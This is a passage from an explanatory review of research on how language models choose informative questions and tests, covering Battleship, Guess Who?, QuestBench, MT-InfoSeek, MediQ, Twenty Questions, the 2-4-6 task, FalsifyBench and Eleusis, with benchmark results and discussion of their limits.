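| Questions, shots and when to ask | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

Better questions alone barely improved the targeting scores, which rose by 0.026 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.021 for GPT-4o. The average EIG rose much more, from 0.242 to 0.469 bits for Llama-4-Scout and from 0.296 to 0.476 bits for GPT-4o, and redundant questions almost disappeared. When the models chose their own questions but their shots were calculated, the targeting scores rose by 0.318 and 0.277, about four-fifths of the gain from all three calculations together.

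Better questions raised Llama-4-Scout's score by 0.056 when the program also aimed the shots, and by 0.026 when it didn't. GPT-4o benefited little either way.

Even Llama's questions were useful when a program used the answers to calculate shots. The program scored 0.614 without questions and 0.685 with Llama's, so judging Llama only by the game's final score would have badly underrated its questioning.

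The ask-or-shoot rule added another 0.023 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.029 for GPT-4o. It spread their questions through the game, but it also led them to ask more, from 11.6 to 15.0 questions for GPT-4o. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of better timing from that of extra questions. To do that, both versions would need to ask the same number of questions.

Grand and colleagues also compared askers on games played on the same board. The asker that sank all the ships in fewer shots won, with the targeting score as a tiebreaker. Alone, Llama-4-Scout beat people in 8% of these comparisons and never beat GPT-5. With all three calculations, it beat people in 82% and GPT-5 in 67%. Its 54 games cost $1.44, compared with $144 for GPT-5 alone. GPT-4o did about as well with the same calculations, but its games cost $51.

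The weaker models' advantage over GPT-5 comes partly from asking more questions. When the program chose both the questions and the shots, GPT-5 still scored slightly below the two weaker models (0.722, against 0.741 and 0.753). Its questions were about as informative as theirs, but it asked only 7.2 per game, while Llama-4-Scout asked 13.9 and GPT-4o asked 11.6. The score does not depend on the number of questions, so GPT-5 gained nothing by leaving half its allowance unused. A score that penalized each question might reverse the order.

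The human comparison also needs care because the researchers recruited participants online and did not require any experience of Battleship. In *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (MIT EECS, 2026), co-author Valerio Pepe says expert players are still hard for all the models to beat. The human players also got their answers from other people, who made slightly more mistakes than GPT-5.

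### Mistakes by the answerer

Grand and colleagues tested 15 models as answerers on 931 questions from the human games, using only questions for which their annotators agreed on the correct answer. The human answerers had got 92.5% of these right. The models answered in several ways, including directly and by writing a Python program that works out the answer from the board. The right-hand column below is for models that both reasoned in writing and wrote a program.

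| Answerer | Direct answer | Written reasoning and program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% | 82.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 62.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| o4-mini | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| o3 | 92.8% | 91.4% |

The average gain across all 15 models was 14.7 percentage points. The reasoning models GPT-5, o4-mini and o3 hardly changed, so almost all of the gain came from models that did poorly when they answered directly. GPT-4o-mini's direct answers were barely better than chance, so an asker that relied on them would have learned almost nothing, however good its questions were.

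About 41% of the questions depended on earlier moves, on earlier conversation or on how the answerer interpreted a vague phrase. People answered these almost as accurately as the simple ones (91.9% versus 92.8%). GPT-5 with reasoning and a program got 98.0% of the simple questions right, but only 88.2% of the others. No model exceeded 90.0% on the harder questions.

A program can run without an error and still answer the wrong question. One person asked whether any horizontal ships remained, and then "is it in either row c or e?" The program printed for the second question tests only whether a horizontal ship remains, in any row. Another program, written for a question about whether the red ship is close to the green one, counts them as close only if they touch. Translation mistakes like these can also distort EIG, because the asker calculates it using the same kind of program.

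The 10% error rate is also more accurate for some answerers and questions than for others. Sometimes people's wrong answers helped the asker. One answerer falsely said that the orange ship was vertical, which led the asker to shoot at a nearby tile and hit the green ship. Grand and colleagues suggest estimating each answerer's reliability during the game instead of fixing it in advance.

Robert Hawkins, a Stanford linguist who did not take part in the study, argues in the MIT EECS article that the main bottleneck is the pragmatic reasoning needed to use answers well, rather than finding the optimal question. The targeting scores partly support this, since better questions alone raised them only a little. But most of the improvement came from calculating where the ships were likely to be, which involves no reasoning about what the answerer meant.

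### The same calculations in Guess Who?

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with Guess Who?, in which the asker identifies a hidden character from a list. They expanded the usual 24 characters to 100 and allowed eight yes-or-no questions followed by a single guess. The asker always used all eight questions, so it never had to choose between asking and guessing. GPT-5 again answered the questions, and each success rate below comes from 60 games.

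| Decisions made by the program | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| Questions | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| Final guess | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Questions and final guess | 72.4% | 90.0% |

Better questions alone helped much more here than in Battleship, adding 15 points for Llama-4-Scout and 11 for GPT-4o, perhaps because applying answers to a list of described characters is easier for the models than working out where four ships could fit on a grid. Even without help, the models asked almost no redundant questions (0.6% for Llama-4-Scout and none for GPT-4o), so the gain must have come from replacing useful questions with better ones.

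With 60 games, each success rate has a standard error of about 4 to 6 points. The 42- and 28-point gains from using both calculations are too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain GPT-4o's 5-point gain from the calculated guess.

GPT-4o's 90% success rate also suggests that the answers were more reliable than the 10% error rate implies. Identifying one of 100 equally likely characters takes 6.6 bits, but eight answers with that error rate could supply at most 4.2 bits, which would limit the success rate to about 76%.

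### The need for a simulator

The calculations need a program that generates possible worlds consistent with the evidence and answers a question in each. The rules of Battleship are simple enough for a programmer to write this program by hand. In Guess Who?, a complete list of characters, each described by 17 traits, replaces the program, and a language model judges which characters fit a question.

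Few real tasks are described as completely as Battleship. In Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better*, Yuanqi Du, who works on AI for chemistry and was not involved in the study, says that understanding the whole space of hypotheses is the hardest part of a search. Chemical and biological samples are also harder to interpret than a Battleship board, according to the article.

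A wrong assumption in the simulator can make a good question look worthless. If a programmer mistakenly assumed that ships never touch, the answer to "Are any ships touching?" would be "no" on every sampled board. The question would have an EIG of zero, although the answer on the real board could be very informative.

BED-LLM avoids a hand-written simulator by asking a language model to list the candidates, but that list may omit the true one. Grand and colleagues suggest that a program could learn to generate possible worlds, as code or as images. Their experiments do not test this, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain if a model had to build its own simulator.

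## Asking for the missing facts in logic, mathematics and medicine

In a logic puzzle or an arithmetic problem, all the rules are given, so a program can check whether a question was the right one without simulating possible worlds. Suppose Alice is smart and three rules apply: anyone smart is jittery, anyone both jittery and worried is pleasant, and anyone pleasant is worried. These facts don't settle whether Alice is pleasant, but knowing whether she is worried would. A "yes" means she is pleasant, since she is also jittery, and a "no" means she isn't, since anyone pleasant is worried. Asking whether she is jittery is redundant because the first rule already gives the answer.

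### One missing fact

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested models on problems that lack exactly one fact. The asker doesn't write a question. It picks one from a list that covers the facts in the problem and includes the option "No questions needed". The problems come in four sets:

- *logic*: puzzles about Alice, with 38 facts to choose from on average
- *planning*: stacks of blocks whose starting positions are partly unknown, where the right question determines the shortest sequence of moves to a goal
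- *mathematics in equations*: school problems without one of the numbers needed for the answer
- *mathematics in words*: the same kind of problem in ordinary language

For the logic set, a program worked backwards from the target to find groups of facts that prove it and groups that disprove it. When two groups differed in a single fact, the program removed that fact and checked that the rest no longer settled the target. For the mathematics sets, 21 people translated word problems into equations. The equations showed which numbers the answer depends on.

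The table gives the share of correct choices for prompts without worked examples or an instruction to reason in writing. All the models are much older than those in use in December 2026.

| Asker | Logic | Planning | Equations | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
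| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Program that searches up to 10 steps | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

The mathematics problems are small, averaging between three and four variables, which may explain the high scores. In logic and planning, only the best models came near 50%, although a simple search program solves almost every problem. Based on the reported averages, a random pick would be right roughly 14% of the time in logic, where several facts often work equally well, and 3% in planning. Asking for written reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's planning score from 7.5% to 34.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 24.5% to 16.4%.

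To test whether the models chose badly because they couldn't solve the problems, Li, Kim and Wang restored the missing fact and had each model try to solve the complete versions. They then rescored each model's questions using only the problems for which it had solved at least one complete version. In planning, GPT-4o's score rose from 24.5% to 33.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's from 47.3% to 53.8%. Even on problems they could solve, the models often failed to identify the missing fact.

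The same test changed almost nothing in logic, but it was much weaker there. The answer to a logic problem is either true or false, and a problem with several suitable facts has several complete versions, so a model that guessed would usually get at least one right. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, found the missing fact in 0.1% of the logic problems but passed the test on 1,101 of the 1,150.

Models were also poor at recognising that a planning problem was incomplete. In a set where 41.8% of the problems lacked a needed fact, they could answer "not sure" instead of giving a plan. GPT-4o did so 0.7% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6%.

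### Several missing facts

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to problems that lack up to four facts. Its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, covers logic, school mathematics, gene regulation, medical diagnosis and Twenty Questions. In every domain except Twenty Questions, the asker requests one fact per turn from a fixed list and decides when to stop and answer.

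Each of these problems has a *minimal sufficient set*, the fewest missing facts that, once known, settle the answer whatever their values turn out to be. The size of this set, *k*, measures how much is missing. QuestBench covers the case where *k* is 1.

In an example from the paper, the asker knows that an animal can swim, so it must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The asker can ask about gills, eggs and feathers.

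| Animal | Has gills | Lays eggs | Has feathers | Facts that identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | depends on the species | no | gills |
| Dolphin | no | no | no | gills and eggs |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes | feathers |
| Turtle | no | yes | no | gills, eggs and feathers |

The minimal sufficient set contains all three facts, so *k* is 3. Only the fact about gills distinguishes a turtle from an egg-laying shark, only the one about eggs distinguishes it from a dolphin, and only the one about feathers distinguishes it from a penguin.

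Some animals can be identified with fewer questions. If the asker learns that the animal has gills, it can stop after one question, because only the shark remains. Identifying the turtle requires all three facts. Huang and colleagues say this of the penguin, but a "yes" about feathers is enough to identify it.

The size of the set depends on both the amount of uncertainty and the questions available. A choice among four equally likely animals has 2 bits of entropy, so an asker free to word its own yes-or-no questions would need only two. It could ask "Is it a shark or a dolphin?" and then one more question to separate the remaining pair.

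Facts can also be useful only in combination. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and all four positions of the switches are equally likely. Asking about one switch has an EIG of zero about whether the lamp is on, but learning both positions gains 1 bit. An asker that looked only one question ahead would therefore score both questions at zero. QuestBench looks for a single fact that flips the answer, which can miss such combinations, so Huang and colleagues had to build their logic problems differently.

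### Why a right answer can hide poor questions

*Final sufficiency* measures whether the asker gathered enough facts to determine the answer, regardless of what it then says. It is 1 if every possibility consistent with those facts gives the same answer, and 0 otherwise. An asker that knows only that the animal has no gills and lays eggs might correctly guess "turtle", but its final sufficiency is 0 because the penguin was still possible. An asker that gathered all three facts and then said "dolphin" would have a final sufficiency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

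The difference is large in medicine because a model can often guess a diagnosis from general knowledge. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations. The asker sees the multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It can then question a simulated patient, a program in which GPT-3.5 selects the relevant facts from the medical record. The table gives accuracy on cases from the MedQA exam set for two models that are now very old.

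| What the model received | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the options | 46.3% | 36.7% |
| Age, sex and main complaint as well | 58.5% | 45.6% |
| The same, with the option of asking questions | 55.1% | 42.2% |
| The same, with a separate check of its confidence before each answer | 60.9% | 50.2% |
| The whole record | 84.7% | 55.8% |

Llama 3 70B was right in nearly half the cases without knowing anything about the patient. Both models did slightly worse when they could ask questions. In most cases they asked none, and GPT-3.5 asked many repeat questions and many that the patient's record couldn't answer. When Li, Balachandran and colleagues removed the repeats from GPT-3.5's conversations and rewrote each conversation as a paragraph, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to slightly above its score without asking questions. The questions had therefore produced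 some useful information, but GPT-3.5 had trouble extracting it from the conversation.

The confidence check had the model rate how sure it was, explain the rating, and keep asking questions until the rating was high enough. This improved accuracy, but nobody has marked which facts each MediQ case requires, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone how often the model had gathered enough facts to answer.

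Huang and colleagues repeated the no-questions test on a newer model, Qwen3-30B Thinking. It was right in 58% to 69% of cases from the initial information alone, depending on the set, and in 86% to 91% with the whole record. A model that never asks questions could therefore score above 60% on parts of this benchmark.

MT-InfoSeek reduces the benefit of guessing by running each problem once for every possible answer. In logic, the target is true in one run and false in the other, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Even so, accuracy overstates how well models ask for missing facts. With three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash gathered enough information in 40.5% of runs but answered correctly in 67.5%. If it were always right with enough information and guessed at random otherwise, it would score about 70%, so guessing can explain the gap between the two figures.

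### Planning all the questions in advance

Huang and colleagues gave the models logic problems and asked how many facts were missing before letting them ask any questions. GPT-5 was right for 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50.0% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

The models in the new test described an incomplete problem as complete only 0.6% of the time. This looks much better than the older models' failure to answer "not sure" in QuestBench, but every problem in the new test was incomplete, so a model that always reported missing facts would have done just as well.

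In another test, Huang and colleagues asked the models to name the missing facts and told them how many to choose. Most logic problems have several minimal sufficient sets, so the prompt ruled out all but the one being scored. When one fact was missing, Gemini 3 Flash named it in 78.0% of problems, GPT-5 in 58.5% and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in 32.5%. Yet gpt-oss-120B solved all of these problems when it was given the missing fact. Compared with QuestBench's logic result, this is stronger evidence that solving a problem and finding what it lacks are different abilities.

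The next table compares these two tests with the full interaction, in which the asker requests one fact at a time. All figures are for logic problems with three missing facts. The gpt-oss models used their high reasoning setting.

| Asker | Right number | Right set, number given | Final sufficiency | Accuracy | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.5% | 16.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 |
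| gpt-oss-120B | 18.5% | 13.0% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.5% | 7.5% | 85.8% | 93.5% | 5.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 27.5% | 8.0% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 12.5% | 9.5% | 56.0% | 71.0% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 40.5% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 |

How well a model planned in advance was a poor predictor of how well it did in the interaction. Qwen3-30B was the best of these models at judging how much was missing and among the better at naming the set of missing facts, but it gathered enough information least often. GPT-5 rarely named the right set in advance but almost always gathered enough information when it could ask one question at a time.

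Huang and colleagues found that models often gathered enough information more reliably when they spread the same number of questions over several turns than when they asked them all at once. One reason is that a reply can show which fact matters next.

Another reason is that the asker can make up to ten requests, which leaves room for mistakes. In 81.5% of these runs, GPT-5 kept asking after it had enough information. Even when only one fact was missing, it asked 2.1 questions on average. Final sufficiency does not penalise this because the benchmark treats all questions as equally burdensome. One of its medical pathways includes both how long the pain has lasted and the findings of a laparoscopy, which requires surgery. A score based on the value of information would treat those two requests very differently.

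### Stopping before the facts are sufficient

Some models instead stop asking too early. In logic, Gemini 3 Flash's final sufficiency fell from 94.5% with one missing fact to 60.3% with two and 40.5% with three, where it asked 2.8 questions on average. Stopping early is especially risky here because the program that answers the questions chooses replies that fit the hidden answer but rule out as few alternatives as possible.

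Qwen3-30B stopped asking questions even earlier on a harder set of mathematics problems with longer chains of equations. With four numbers missing, it asked only 1.1 questions on average and gathered enough information in 26.4% of runs. GPT-5-mini asked exactly four questions and gathered enough information every time.

Huang and colleagues tested how much of the failure comes from stopping too soon. They reran the logic problems with three missing facts and rejected any answer given before the third question. The models could still choose their own questions and stop any time after the third.

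| Asker | Final sufficiency, free to stop | Final sufficiency, early answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 27.5% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 56.0% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 88.7% |

The two Qwen models improved clearly, while the changes in the other two models were small enough to be due to chance. For Qwen3-30B, the rule removed about a third of the failures. In the remaining failures, the model asked at least three questions and still lacked a fact it needed.

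The rule prevents early answers, but a rejection also signals to the model that it had too little information, and the Qwen models then asked more questions than the rule required. Some of the improvement may come from this hint, which a model working for a real user would not normally receive.

Even the ordinary prompt includes a reminder that the initial facts are insufficient and that the model must ask. Without this reminder, Qwen3-4B's final sufficiency in logic fell by 14 points, while GPT-5-mini's hardly changed. The main results are therefore weak evidence about whether models ask real users questions without being told to.

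How well a model gathers information also depends on the subject, so a single ranking of models by how well they ask questions would hide these differences. In the gene problems, the asker has to predict the final state of a network in which genes switch one another on and off. With four starting values missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough information in about 91% of runs and GPT-5 in 52% to 63%. In the logic problems with three facts missing, GPT-5 did better, with 95.5% compared with 38.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

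### Recovering from a poor first question

In logic, a wasted first question usually did little harm if the next one was good. Huang and colleagues compared runs in which the first question found a needed fact with runs in which the first question missed and the second found one. Final sufficiency differed by no more than 5 percentage points for 12 of the 14 models and by no more than 10 for the other two.

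The comparison leaves out runs in which neither question turned up a needed fact, so it does not measure the full effect of a bad start. The bad starts it does include are runs in which the model found a needed fact on its second turn and so had already begun to recover.

The correlations across models fit the idea that persistence matters more when more facts are missing. With one missing fact, models that asked better questions in the first three turns more often gathered enough information (a correlation of 0.60). With three missing facts, this link disappeared (−0.05), while the correlation between the number of questions and gathering enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66. The link with the number of questions is partly unavoidable, since a model that requests more facts from a fixed list will eventually cover more of the needed ones.

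### The order of questions in a diagnosis

In medicine, one finding often determines which question is worth asking next. On their project page, Huang and colleagues give the example of a patient with pain in the upper limb. If the pain is worst in the hand, the asker should next ask whether the fingers change colour in the cold. If it is worst in the forearm, the asker should check for redness instead.

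The medical part of MT-InfoSeek uses 59 diagnostic pathways from textbooks and guidelines. The asker receives the first findings on a pathway and has to request the rest by choosing questions from a list that also contains irrelevant ones. The next table gives GPT-5-mini's accuracy when three findings were missing.

| Findings gathered | Followed the pathway's order | Different order |
|---|---|---|
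| All three | 82.0% of 61 runs | 61.7% of 60 runs |
| Only some | 52.9% of 210 runs | 25.8% of 31 runs |

The 20-point gap in the top row is surprising, because both groups ended with the same facts. The order of the questions may affect how well the model interprets the findings. But a model that understands a condition is also more likely to ask in the right order and to recognise the diagnosis. Giving a model the same findings in different orders would separate these explanations.

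Medical knowledge has a large effect. When Huang and colleagues added all 59 pathways to the prompt, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 55.7% to 88.4%, and Qwen3-4B's from 32.2% to 78.4%. GPT-5-mini gathered every finding in the right order in 243 runs, up from 61. When it gathered them all in a different order, it was still right in 14 of 15 runs, so most of the penalty for doing so disappeared. The prompt used almost the same wording as the problems, which probably made the pathways easier to follow than a real guideline.

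In this part, a language model replies to each question by matching it to a finding on the pathway. In a manual check of 200 replies, 7% were clearly wrong and another 5% were debatable. In a typical mistake, the replying model answered a question about the type of hair loss by saying how long it had lasted. Such errors could give an asker facts it had not requested, but they are too rare to explain most of the failures.

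### Informative questions and wrong guesses in Twenty Questions

In the Twenty Questions part, the asker writes its own questions, so there is no fixed list of facts and no minimal sufficient set. Huang and colleagues instead scored each question by its normalised expected information gain (EIG), the share of the remaining uncertainty that the question is expected to remove. The table covers games with the same 111 items that Hu and colleagues used. Each model played once with GPT-5-mini as the answerer and once with Qwen3-30B Instruct.

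| Asker | Normalised EIG, GPT-5-mini answering | Games won | Normalised EIG, Qwen3-30B answering | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.205 | 54.1% | 0.211 | 39.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.177 | 47.7% | 0.168 | 45.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.203 | 42.3% | 0.225 | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.167 | 27.9% | 0.154 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.156 | 22.5% | 0.169 | 20.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.156 | 17.1% | 0.178 | 20.7% |

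Models that asked more informative questions generally won more often, but informativeness did not fully account for win rates. When GPT-5-mini answered the questions, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini asked almost equally informative ones, yet GPT-5's win rate was 12 percentage points higher. Gemini 3 Flash also won more often than GPT-5-mini, despite asking less informative questions.

GPT-5's success rate was 14 points lower with the other answerer, although its questions scored about the same. With 111 games per result, chance could explain part of this drop. Huang and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini's replies on 1,669 turns and found that 99.9% were right. They included only turns where two stronger models had agreed on a definite "yes" or "no", which excludes the ambiguous questions, where answerers are most likely to differ.

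The normalised EIG is an estimate that a program calculates from a pool of 405 candidates, with Qwen3-30B Instruct judging the answer to each question for each candidate. The asker is not given this pool, so it may be working from very different possibilities, as in Guess My City. For a second group of 200 hidden objects, the pool has 188 candidates, so at least 12 of the objects are missing from it unless the group contains repeats. The scores still agree reasonably well with human judgement. One person picked the better question in each of 200 pairs without seeing the scores, and picked the higher-scoring one 76.5% of the time.

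Within games, uncertainty fell quickly at first and then levelled off, usually before the program's belief had settled on one candidate. The models were good at finding the broad category but worse at separating the few similar things left in it. Their later questions also more often had no clear "yes" or "no" answer for the remaining candidates. Some models also lost track of earlier replies. In one game, the answers had pointed to something like a bear, but Qwen3-4B went back to possibilities that earlier answers had ruled out and guessed wrong.

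Huang and colleagues tested guessing separately from asking by giving several models the same finished dialogues and having each name the target. Stronger models were right more often, so some games failed even though the replies contained enough information for a better guess. The experiment can't show whether the stronger models combined the replies more accurately or knew more about the objects.

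Changing the guesser also helped in Arnould and colleagues' Twenty Questions games, but it made almost no difference in Zhou and colleagues' number game.

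## Choosing tests to discover a hidden rule

A scientist usually can't ask for a missing fact and has to run an experiment instead. Researchers study this with games in which the asker proposes an example and the answerer says only whether it fits a hidden rule. As in Twenty Questions, each reply gives at most one bit of information. But the candidates are rules, and the asker usually has to think of them without being given a list.

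### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, heard whether each set fitted, and announced the rule when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

Suppose the hidden rule is "rising numbers" and a student guesses "even numbers rising by two". Testing 8, 10, 12 gets a "yes", but so would every other set that fits the guess, because all of them are rising, so no number of these tests can expose the error. Testing 1, 2, 3 exposes it, because the guess predicts a "no" and the answer is "yes". Testing 6, 4, 2 also breaks the guessed pattern, but both rules predict a "no", so the answer can't show which is right.

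Six students were right at their first announcement, and 22 were wrong. The six had tested an average of 8.0 sets, compared with 3.7 for the others. They had also tested more sets that conflicted with their written reasons than sets that agreed with them. The average ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets was 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the others. Fifteen of the 22 had tested no conflicting sets.

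### When a test that fits the guess is informative

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) called a test *positive* if it should fit the current guess and *negative* if it should not. They argued that positive tests are often a good choice. The table shows why, using four rules that the sequence 2, 4, 6 fits.

| Possible rule | 8, 10, 12 | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 4, 2 |
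|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | yes | no | no |
| Any rising numbers | yes | yes | no |
| Even numbers rising by two, none above 10 | no | no | no |
| Numbers that add up to 12 | no | no | yes |
| EIG if all four are equally likely (bits) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

If the guess is "even numbers rising by two", 8, 10, 12 is a positive test, and it has the highest EIG of the three. It becomes uninformative only when just the first two rules remain.

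The table also shows that a test's EIG depends on which rules the asker has considered. Without "any rising numbers" on the list, the answer to 1, 2, 3 is "no" under every remaining rule, so testing it has an EIG of zero. An asker that hasn't thought of the broader rule therefore has no EIG-based reason to run the test that would reveal it.

Klayman and Ha worked out when positive tests are more likely than negative ones to refute a guess. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a guess about its cause also picks out 1% of people, half of whom have the disease. Checking someone who fits the guess (a positive test) has a 50% chance of refuting it, while checking someone from the other 99% (a negative test) has only about a 0.5% chance.

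Positive tests are generally more likely than negative tests to refute a guess if the guess covers about as many cases as the true rule and the true rule covers fewer than half of all cases. Wason's rule meets the second condition, since about one in six sets of three numbers is in rising order. But the guess "even numbers rising by two" covers far fewer sets, and every set it covers also fits the true rule, so a positive test can't refute it.

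### FalsifyBench

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with categories, because models have very likely seen that task in training. In one game, the asker sees a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier. All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is "animal". The asker has 20 turns. On each turn it either guesses the rule or tests three new items, stating its current hypothesis and its reasons. A wrong guess uses up the turn but has no other penalty.

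A test fits the rule only if all three of its items do. If the hypothesis is "vertebrate", an ant, a crab and a snail make a good negative test, because the answer "Conform" refutes the hypothesis. An ant, an oak and a hammer also make a negative test, but the answer "Do not conform" does not refute it.

A second copy of the asker's model answers the asker's questions. It also reads the hypothesis and the reasons for each test, and labels the test as meant to confirm if the asker seems to expect all three items to fit, or as meant to falsify if not. A different model therefore labels each asker's tests. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a person check samples of the answers, but they report no such check of the labels.

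Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75%, gpt-oss-120B 68%, GLM-5 58%, DeepSeek-V3.1 41%, MiniMax-M2.5 35%, Qwen3.5-9B 21% and GPT-5-Nano 12%. The other five were GPT-5-Mini, gpt-oss-20B, Kimi-K2.5, Llama-4-Maverick and Mistral-Small-24B. Stronger models were available by December 2026.

Models that ran more confirming tests won less often (a rank correlation of −0.78). Across all 1,200 games, the odds of winning with only confirming tests were 0.016 times the odds with none. Based on the coefficients Bertolazzi and colleagues report, a typical model would win about 88% of games with only falsifying tests and about 10% with only confirming tests.

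These figures probably overstate the effect of the tests themselves, because the calculation adjusts for differences between models but not between hidden rules. "Artifact" was by far the hardest rule and also had the highest share of confirming tests. An asker that can't think of a category broader than "musical instrument" may both keep testing musical instruments and lose the game.

Refuting guesses was also not enough to win, because the asker still has to think of a better one. gpt-oss-20B had the highest share of tests that refuted its current hypothesis (59%), but two other models won more games. In lost games, the strongest models often proposed rules about spelling, such as that all the items start with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such rule in 92% of the games it lost. However, it had more chances to do so in those games, since a loss takes all 20 turns and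 its wins took 5.6 on average.

### Prompts that change the tests

Changing how a model tests gives better evidence about cause than comparing different models. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a number game with 45 tests and 80 games per result. A program checked each test against the model's stated guess, so nobody had to infer the model's intention. One prompt told the model to reverse a property of its previous example, for instance by following rising numbers with falling ones. Another told it to find two rules, one for the sets of numbers that fit and one for those that don't.

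The two prompts raised average success from 42% to 56% for six models that wrote out their reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and three sizes of Qwen3. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the same Qwen3 models averaged 19%. The first prompt raised this to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

The prompts may have worked partly by suggesting new rules. Reversing a property draws attention to it, whatever the answer is. A model can also improve without running more tests that conflict with its guess. Written reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of conflicting to agreeing tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

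### Eleusis and the decision to commit

A wrong guess costs little in FalsifyBench. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, made it expensive, using a version of Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s. A secret rule, such as "colours must alternate", decides which cards are accepted. On each of up to 30 turns, the asker plays one of the 12 cards in its hand and learns whether the rule accepts it. It also writes down its best current rule and how confident it is, and decides whether to make an official guess. The score for finding the rule is

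$$\text{score} = (31 - \text{turns}) - 2 \times \text{wrong guesses}$$

An asker that finds the rule on turn 10 after two wrong guesses scores 21 − 4 = 17. A program checks each guess by simulating 100 continuations of the game and testing whether the guessed rule and the true rule accept the same cards.

The experiment covered 26 rules, with three games for each rule and model. The average scores were:

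| Asker | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 16.2 |
| GLM 4.7 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 | about 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 14.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini, gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3 Flash with low reasoning | about 13 |
| gpt-oss-20B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 to 12 |

All 12 models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence in a rule, the rule was often right only about 20% of the time. Each turn is counted separately in this figure, so a wrong rule that a model keeps for ten turns counts ten times.

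Overconfidence can lower a model's score. If a rule has probability $p$ of being right, guessing it now instead of a turn later saves 1 point with probability $p$ and loses 2 points otherwise. Guessing now therefore raises the expected score only if $p - 2(1 - p) > 0$, or $p > 2/3$. A model that is 80% confident should expect to gain 0.4 points by guessing, but if the rule is right only 20% of the time, it loses 1.4 points on average. Most models avoided some of this loss by rarely guessing until they reported at least 80% or 90% confidence.

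GPT-5.2, by contrast, waited too long to guess. It made only 0.28 wrong guesses per game, but after first writing down the correct rule, it waited an average of 3.5 turns before guessing. In a later version of the results, hosted on Hugging Face, GPT-5.2 Pro found the rule in 97% of games, more than any other model, but ranked fifth by score because it waited 4.6 turns.

Louapre rescored the same games to separate finding the rule from committing to it. The new score ignores wrong guesses and is based on the first turn on which the model's written rule was correct. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 17.0 to 20.5. Among the original 12 models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, more than 4 points each. GPT-5.2 gained because it had waited too long to guess, and Haiku because it had guessed too often.

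The rescoring does not show whether the asker played informative cards, but one of Haiku's mistakes suggests that this matters. The true rule was that ranks come in pairs. Haiku guessed that ranks come in pairs and that the cards must also alternate between spades and diamonds, which was too narrow, like "even numbers rising by two". The last accepted card was the nine of spades, so playing a nine of hearts or clubs would have exposed the mistake, if Haiku had one in its hand.

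### Early commitment in search problems

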